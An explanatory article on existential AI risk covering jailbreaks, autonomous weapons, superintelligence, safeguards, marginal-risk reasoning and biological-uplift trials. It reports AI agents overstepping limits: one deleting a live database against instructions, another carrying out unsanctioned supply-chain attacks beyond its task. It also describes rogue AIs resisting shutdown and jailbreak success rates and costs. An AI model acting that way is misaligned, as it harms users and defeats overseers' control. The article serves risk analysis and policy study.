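# Existential risk from jailbroken AI models, autonomous weapons and superintelligence

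## What makes a risk existential, and why these three pathways are listed together

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Discussions of it often focus on three pathways. In the first, someone jailbreaks an AI model, which means getting it to give help its developer meant it to refuse, and uses it to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack. In the second, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, spread among armed forces and make wars more likely or worse. In the third, developers build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task that matters, and lose control of it.

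The three dangers may not be similar in size, though listing them together suggests that they are. People commonly use the word "catastrophe" for a billion-dollar cyberattack, a world war and human extinction alike.

### Extinction, collapse and permanent loss of control

The modern idea of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A disaster that people survive can therefore still be existential if it destroys nearly everything their descendants might have had.

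Toby Ord, another philosopher, starts from the same idea in *The Precipice* (2020) and sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in. The three kinds are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord illustrated collapse with a catastrophe that ruins the environment as well as civilization. The environmental damage matters because survivors with good land and intact knowledge would presumably rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI dangers, cites work that treats a collapse without recovery as possible but extremely improbable.

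Extinction would be the easiest of these outcomes to check for, but it is not an adequate definition of existential catastrophe. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes early.

For AI, the version of Ord's dystopia that matters most is a permanent loss of control, in which humans stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take the power back. This fits Ord's category imperfectly, because a world that machines ran kindly and well might contain a great deal of value and would then hardly be a dystopia. The argument for including it anyway is that when people can never reverse an arrangement, their whole future depends on its having been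 right. Someone could reject this value judgment while agreeing with every factual claim about what AI will do.

A global catastrophe, by contrast, is worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Authors disagree about how large the harm must be to qualify. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population, which today is some 800 million people. They count everyone affected, not only those killed, so their examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a much lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

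Some documents do not separate catastrophic risks from existential ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a single class of "catastrophic and existential risks", whose consequences are widespread and difficult to reverse. The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, produced it with contributors from companies and universities in many countries. Evidence that a harm would be difficult to reverse supports calling it catastrophic, but leaves open whether it is existential, because an existential harm would be impossible to reverse.

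### The lower bar in law

Lawmakers use "catastrophic" for something smaller again. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

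- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same threshold and list. An earlier version, described in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that text with California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

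Fifty people are about one in 160 million of those now alive. That threshold is reasonable for statutes that mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, because a reporting duty that began only when humanity was in danger would come too late to be useful. But when a company discloses a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, it does not necessarily mean that anyone there believes humanity's survival is at stake.

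Neither law's definition counts the risk from information a model provides if that information is publicly available, in substantially similar form, from a source other than this kind of AI model. Both definitions also exclude the federal government's lawful activity, including the US military's lawful use of frontier models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Courts need a firmer test, so both statutes set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, including later adjustments to the model. The World Internet Conference defines the frontier by capability rather than a fixed number, because the frontier changes over time. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools. Agents can do damage directly. The World Internet Conference cites a July 2025 case in which an agent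 on a coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had asked it to pause changes.

Safeguards are a developer's measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use and banning accounts. Several of these depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. An open-weight model can run elsewhere because anyone can download its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

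### How published lists group the dangers

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside drew up one of the best-known lists of catastrophic AI risks in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, summarises it under four headings. "Malicious use" covers people who set out to do harm. "AI race" covers what competition pushes states and companies to do, such as rushing development and handing decisions to machines. "Organisational risks" are accidents, leaks and thefts at AI developers. "Rogue AIs" are systems that pursue flawed goals, seek power or resist shutdown.

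The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), to which over 100 experts contributed, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last are the effects of wide deployment on the economy and society. Loss of control falls under malfunctions, alongside everyday failures such as fabricated information and faulty code. Systemic risks include risks to human autonomy, where a slow loss of human influence would most naturally belong.

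The three pathways land in different places depending on who is sorting:

| List | Jailbroken models | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Malicious use for biological weapons, AI race for cyberwarfare | AI race | Rogue AIs |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | No heading | Malfunctions, as loss of control |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misuse | Misalignment |
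| World Internet Conference | Misuse and criminal risks, with the spread of dangerous capabilities also under catastrophic and existential risks | Outside its scope | Catastrophic and existential risks |

Of the three, autonomous weapons are the most likely to be left out. The World Internet Conference calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but does not cover them, in keeping with its focus on civilian uses. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and none of its headings covers autonomous weapons. Rules for developers also omit them. According to Chin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators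 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

Part of the reason is probably that these documents address companies that train general-purpose models, while diplomats deal with weapons in separate arms-control talks. Whether a danger appears on these lists is therefore poor evidence of its size, including for autonomous weapons, which they omit. Chin considers the choice and grouping of risks in this literature fairly subjective. Grey and Segerie add that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in one catalogue fit no single category.

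The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact, but the other three lists sort them largely by cause, which partly explains why the three pathways are listed together. Each may be the worst outcome of a different kind of cause: a malicious person, a rivalry between states, or the AI system itself.

### Who intends the harm

When someone uses a jailbroken model to cause harm, the harm is deliberate. Chin classes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional and caused by humans, with a capable model and a direct path from the attacker to the harm. The model competently does what a malicious person asks, so the failure lies in its safeguards rather than its abilities.

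A state that buys autonomous weapons may intend only to deter a rival or win a limited fight, and still get a war it never wanted. The Center for AI Safety compares the danger to the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" and describes a "flash war", in which automated forces on two sides react to each other in unexpected ways and escalate rapidly. It also describes a slower, more ordinary mechanism, in which leaders who risk machines instead of soldiers face less political resistance to using force. Grey and Segerie classify these weapons under misuse, which fits a government or terrorist group that sends drones to massacre people, but the "AI race" heading better describes an unwanted war.

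The superintelligence pathway doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The developers want a useful system, but it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend. This pathway can overlap with malicious use. One month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used the model to run an agent called ChaosGPT with the stated aim of destroying humanity. The agent had no ability to do so. A far more capable successor would involve both pathways, beginning with malicious use and ending in a loss of control.

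Intent matters in practice because a measure that works on one kind of actor can be useless against another. Chin lists checking customers' identities and detecting malicious use as measures against intentional harm, and better accountability and analysis of past failures as measures against unintentional harm. Identity checks could stop a terrorist from opening an account, but they would do nothing about two governments whose officers all follow their own side's rules, or about a system whose authorised developers have misjudged its goals.

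### Chains of steps, direct causes and risk factors

Although the actors differ, all three claims describe a chain of steps in which each step matters only if the one before it happens. Chin breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For example, a model with dangerous knowledge is the hazard, the release of a weapon is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. An existential claim needs at least one more step, from mass death to no recovery.

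The probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 1 in 2 chance over some period that a jailbroken model gives a would-be attacker real help. With that help, the attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of releasing a working weapon. A release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that humanity never recovers from such a disaster. The chance of a worldwide disaster by this route is then 1 in 200, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. Strong evidence about whether jailbroken models help attackers would not reduce the uncertainty about whether humanity would recover.

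Multiplying probabilities this way is easy to abuse. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and an attacker skilled enough to clear one obstacle is probably better than average at the next, so treating the steps as independent tends to give too low an answer. An author can also make almost any risk look close to zero by splitting the path into many steps and giving each a modest probability. The result also covers only one route, and other routes to the same outcome add to the total, as do repeated attempts. Even so, numbers help people see where they disagree. Ord defends giving them for this reason in *The precipice*, preferring a specific estimate that others can correct to vague language he could hide behind.

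The three pathways are disputed at different steps. For superintelligence, most of the dispute is about the early steps, such as whether anyone will build an AI system capable of taking power permanently and whether it would try. If one succeeded, there would be little argument that the result was existential, except over whether a well-run machine world would have value. For attacks aided by jailbroken models and wars fought with autonomous weapons, the early steps are easier to believe because people have used biological weapons and fought world wars before. The dispute there is about the last step, whether the harm would be not just enormous but impossible to recover from.

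This difference resembles the one between direct causes and risk factors. A direct cause brings about the catastrophe itself, as an engineered pandemic would if it left no survivors. A risk factor makes another cause more likely or more deadly. In the invented example, a war might wreck public health services and so double the chance that a release became a worldwide disaster. The final figure would also double, to 1 in 10,000, although the war would not directly cause the extinction. Grey and Segerie call such conditions risk amplifiers, and their list includes competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination.

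Superintelligence is a possible direct cause of existential catastrophe. A biological attack is too, though this is more disputable. Autonomous weapons seem to be mainly a risk factor. They seem unlikely to kill everyone themselves, but they could help start or widen a war between nuclear-armed states, in which other weapons would cause most of the deaths. Large cyberattacks are probably also mainly a risk factor. A factor that slightly raises the odds of several different catastrophes can matter more than an improbable direct cause.

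The three pathways feed one another, which makes their combined risk harder to estimate. The Center for AI Safety warns that competitive pressure may lead states to accept a risk of extinction over their own defeat. A government in that position might field autonomous weapons early and also rush a powerful AI system past its safety tests. If an AI takeover followed, the rivalry would be part of the explanation, and adding the three pathways together as separate risks could count the same catastrophe twice, once under weapons and once under superintelligence.

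## What a jailbreak is and what it gives an attacker

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should have stopped. A narrow jailbreak produces one forbidden answer and fails on the next question, while a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. This makes a universal jailbreak more useful to an attacker whose plan has many steps. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity.

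Many jailbreaks are trivial. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a draft scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from "informational" to "critical". A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what attackers can already do with existing tools, works on more tasks, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system that November.

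### Four problems that people confuse with jailbreaks

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, whereas anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it. The company cannot fix an altered copy of a model on someone else's computer.

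Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model's weights can, even if the stolen model had resisted every jailbreak. Theft is a failure of computer security, so METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published commitments, separates information security from the safeguards on a model in use.

Hiding the purpose of a request is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. A hospital's security team and an extortionist may ask for the same check of the same software. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses of such high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. If the extortionist gets help that the developer meant to offer everyone, the model has worked as designed. A better filter would do little to prevent this, because the two requests can be identical, but checking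 who the users are might help.

An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions as separate routes to harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case of the second in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In the simulations, AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test, but it carried out attacks outside the scope of the task. These attacks resulted from misalignment rather than a jailbreak.

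### What each safeguard is for

Developers use several safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses. One is training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and can block an exchange even when the model would have complied. They are usually also AI systems, and their developers decide how cautious to make them. Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic trained a new filter after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model. The new filter stopped the technique more than 99% of the time but, according to The Decoder, also flagged harmless requests more often during everyday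 coding.

Developers can monitor accounts for patterns across many messages. They may miss the first harmful answer but still prevent later ones by restricting or banning the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

Vetted access gives researchers and defenders help that would be too risky to offer everyone. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use. Vetting directly addresses the problem of users hiding their purpose, though an approved user can still turn out to be malicious or lose control of their account.

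### How much effort it takes

Testers still find jailbreaks in leading models, but they have to work much harder against the best-defended ones. AISI's latest *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Expert testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, which took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one.

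Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI jailbreaking times of 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In data from a public competition, AISI found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. How much effort developers put into defences seemed to matter most.

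Safeguards were similarly uneven in 2026. Before Claude Fable 5 came out in June, the US government, AISI and others tested its safeguards for thousands of hours, and Anthropic said none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI then ran the same automated attacks against four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attacker who can choose between models will pick one that is cheap to jailbreak, so the strongest safeguards protect the public less than their test results suggest.

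Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For two models released in November 2026, the security company reports 6.2% for biological misuse of Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 11 tries at the higher rate and about 50 at the lower. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist a similar one. Each failure also gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker's account.

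Results measured in hours, dollars and percentages cannot be converted into one another. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare.

### From "no model is fully resistant" to "anyone can get dangerous help"

The first of these claims is about what some expert can do with enough time, and it doesn't by itself imply the second, which is about everyone. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a comparable jailbreak. But if someone publishes a working jailbreak, novices can use that one, at least until the developer blocks it.

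The answer also has to be correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks could make a model up to 91% less useful, and that more capable models did no better. Among newer models, the more capable ones do keep more of their abilities. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much worse.

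Jailbroken models still perform somewhat worse on harder work. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall, and in a preliminary test on an agent task the average loss was 40%. The benchmarks were also multiple-choice, whereas someone following a long set of instructions has to notice when a step is wrong. An expert might notice, but novices, who have the most to gain from the model, are the least able to check its answers.

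Attackers, unlike official testers, must also avoid detection. This is harder when a project needs months of advice, because each request is another chance to be caught. An attacker who needs only one answer may finish before anyone looks at the account. A company that detects an attacker can ban the account, but the attacker keeps any answers already received and can try another company.

### Marginal risk

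Finally, the help must exceed what the attacker could already get from books, the internet or a downloadable model. The extra danger is called marginal risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for the amount by which an open-weight release would raise or lower a risk relative to existing alternatives. The same comparison works for jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 3 in 1,000 chance of success using existing resources and a 4 in 1,000 chance with a jailbroken model. The marginal risk is 1 in 1,000, even though the attacker would have used the jailbroken model in all four successes per 1,000 attempts.

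Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have given an attacker something valuable, but the same finding today scores zero for severity because every security scanner already detects it. California's SB 53 similarly excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere.

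The comparison can decide real disputes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how US export controls led the company to suspend Fable 5 for all users on June 12, before the government lifted the controls on June 30. The jailbreak that Amazon reported had prompted the controls. Anthropic maintained that this jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work. If so, it added little to what an attacker could do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, which is a good reason for outsiders to make such comparisons.

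It is difficult to estimate how much risk open models add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judged the research at the time insufficient to establish this marginal risk in areas including cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) said it was still unclear how much risk such models add compared with closed ones, which doesn't mean that the added risk is small.

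Deciding what to release by marginal risk also has a weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI used models people could already access as the baseline for its open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% of its previous value, the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high.

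### Why open-weight models change the question

Most safeguards work only on the developer's own computers, so once a model's weights are public, refusal training is almost the only one left. People can often remove it cheaply. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who don't know how to do so themselves.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cybersecurity skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps closed models made in April 2026.

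A jailbreak of a leading closed model matters most in the months before open models catch up, because after that an attacker can get the same ability without one. Better safeguards on the closed model therefore only delay attackers. This delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", gives defenders time to repair software or strengthen other protections, though a few months is short for either.

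Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Their argument is more convincing for altering a model than for using it. AISI estimated that running one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with roughly $85 on the closed models in its comparison.

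Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for a jailbreak to expose. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In October 2026 AISI found it effective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily after someone retrains them.

### A weak model that answers everything, or a strong one jailbroken once

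Suppose one company offers a weak model that refuses nothing, and another offers a strong model that a user jailbreaks once before being banned. The weak model gives more harmful answers, so it has the worse safety record by that count. But if a search engine could find everything in those answers, the weak model adds almost no danger, however many people use it.

Even a tiny increase in each user's chance of success matters when there are many users. A thousand malicious users who each gain a one-in-a-million chance of success add as much expected harm as one who gains a one-in-a-thousand chance. The weak model could therefore be more dangerous than the strong one if it had enough malicious users, or if the strong model's single answer was of little use.

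The strong model probably adds more danger when one answer is enough to cause harm, because banning the user afterward would be too late. An answer that revealed an unknown flaw in software used by millions of people might be enough. One conversation is likely to help an attacker much less with a biological weapon, which requires long practical work as well as information. If the user shares the jailbreak before the company blocks it, other people can also repeat it after the ban, from accounts the company has no reason to suspect.

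## Whether a jailbroken model could help someone make a biological weapon

The argument that jailbroken models make biological attacks more likely has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death with a biological weapon.
2. What stops them is a lack of knowledge or skill.
3. A model without working safeguards can supply what they lack.
4. The remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials, passing the checks on DNA orders and avoiding detection, would not stop them.

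All four premises have to be true of the same people. A trained biologist may need little help from a model, while someone with no training may need more than any model can provide. If nearly everyone who wants to carry out a biological attack is in one of these two groups, jailbroken models add little danger, even though each premise is true of somebody.

### Who would try

A few people have tried to make biological weapons. The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo tried in the 1990s and failed, but it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. States have gone much further. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought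 they were doing basic or defensive science.

Few individuals or small groups are known to have tried to make a biological weapon. Most terrorist groups claim to fight for some population, and an epidemic would kill those people too. Guns and bombs are also easier to get and more predictable. But the record mostly covers people who thought they had a chance. Someone who dismissed the idea as hopeless would have left no trace, and might reconsider if a model seemed able to help. Nobody has a good estimate of how many such people there are, which makes every estimate of the risk more uncertain.

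### Whether skill is the obstacle

Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members but failed to make a working biological weapon. People who see tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing, as the main barrier often cite this failure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even well-funded state programmes struggled because such knowledge is hard to transfer and depends on how well teams work together. If she is right, a model's written answers would not supply the practical skill that would-be weapon makers lack.

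Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a written procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They think learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, which are common: US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living systems.

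Those figures show that many people learn routine laboratory work, usually with teachers and colleagues nearby, but not that one person could do it alone and in secret. If hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skills, lack of skill can't be the main reason attacks are so rare, and a model that taught those skills would add little. The wider argument about AI therefore depends on expert judgement being scarce, even though basic skills are easy to get, and on a model being able to supply enough of that judgement to matter.

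### The Active Site trial

The largest public test of whether a model can do this for beginners took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on it for Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

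The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off, so the AI group had roughly the same access as an attacker who had bypassed the filters.

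The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Nobody gave them technical instructions or told them which materials to pick from the inventory, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

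Three of the tasks made up the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%), although some summaries of the trial say that nobody finished. The trial treated the tasks as separate exercises, so none of these nine people carried a single project through from beginning to end.

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was on a basic task, keeping cells alive and growing, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the others completed. Among people who attended almost every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

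These results partly support both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Experts had expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. Other tasks were much harder than the experts expected. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people can learn some "tacit" skills by watching videos. Anyone can already watch those videos, so they are not part of the marginal risk from AI.

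### What the result rules out

The people with AI completed the core tasks about four-fifths as often as the people without it (5.2% versus 6.6%). With only nine successes across both groups, chance could easily explain the difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the true rate with it could have been anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed under these conditions, but it is not evidence against a doubling.

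The interval includes the relative effect that people had predicted, which was a little more than a doubling of the success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while specialists and skilled forecasters in a survey predicted 12% and 27%. All these numbers were far too high. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

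The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches the one on the main result by coincidence. They added this analysis because completion rates were so low, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. Even so, a modest benefit fits the whole set of results better than no benefit does.

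The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because the researchers provided both. The models it tested are also old by now. METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million, with four people working on the trial full-time for more than a year. By the time a study this slow is published, attackers will usually have stopped using the models it tested.

### Missing skill or wrong advice

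Whether newer models would help more depends on why the beginners failed. More accurate answers could help a lot if the models had misled them, but would help little if the beginners lacked the manual skill for lab work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their reanalysis, a joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, concentrates on the only one of the three core tasks on which the internet-only group had the higher completion rate. That task began with choosing the right components from a list, a decision that required no manual skill.

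Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. But many had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 used the right components in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part is 41%, rather than 21% (12 of 56).

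If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose well may also have been more careful workers. It also covers only one of the three tasks each participant had to complete. But it makes lack of manual skill a much less convincing explanation for the trial's result.

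Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that set participants back, and that they give better answers to badly worded questions. They suggest that future trials could find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but beginners may still fail with more accurate advice, and only another laboratory trial can show how much it helps them succeed.

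### Help with work on a computer

The effect of AI has grown in studies that test only written answers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early studies of this kind. OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to biological threats and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

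*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result with later models. Across eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. But a beginner can score well on such problems just by passing on a model's answer, so the result doesn't imply that AI makes beginners four times as likely to succeed in making a weapon.

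Models now far outscore specialists on some of these tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. Such scores help identify models that know too little to be dangerous, but they are less useful for ranking models that already beat the experts.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an exercise in which beginners used either the company's new Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small, that one participant's result was far from the rest and that the findings were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit,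 so it should barely change anyone's opinion. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

### Trials with trained biologists

Trained people can make better use of a model's answers, and several trials have examined how much they gain. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus. The virus was difficult to work with but already described in published research. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the attempt fail.

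Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and their plans contained an average of 4.3 critical errors. The average was 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Plans written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those from a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a workable plan, and the best one contained two critical errors.

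The model did about as well without the biologists. In five runs with only software tools to help, its plans averaged 4.0 critical errors. The biologists seem to have added little to the model's own knowledge on this task, and they didn't catch enough of its mistakes. Anthropic also notes that this kind of work is difficult even for experts, so a good plan is only the start.

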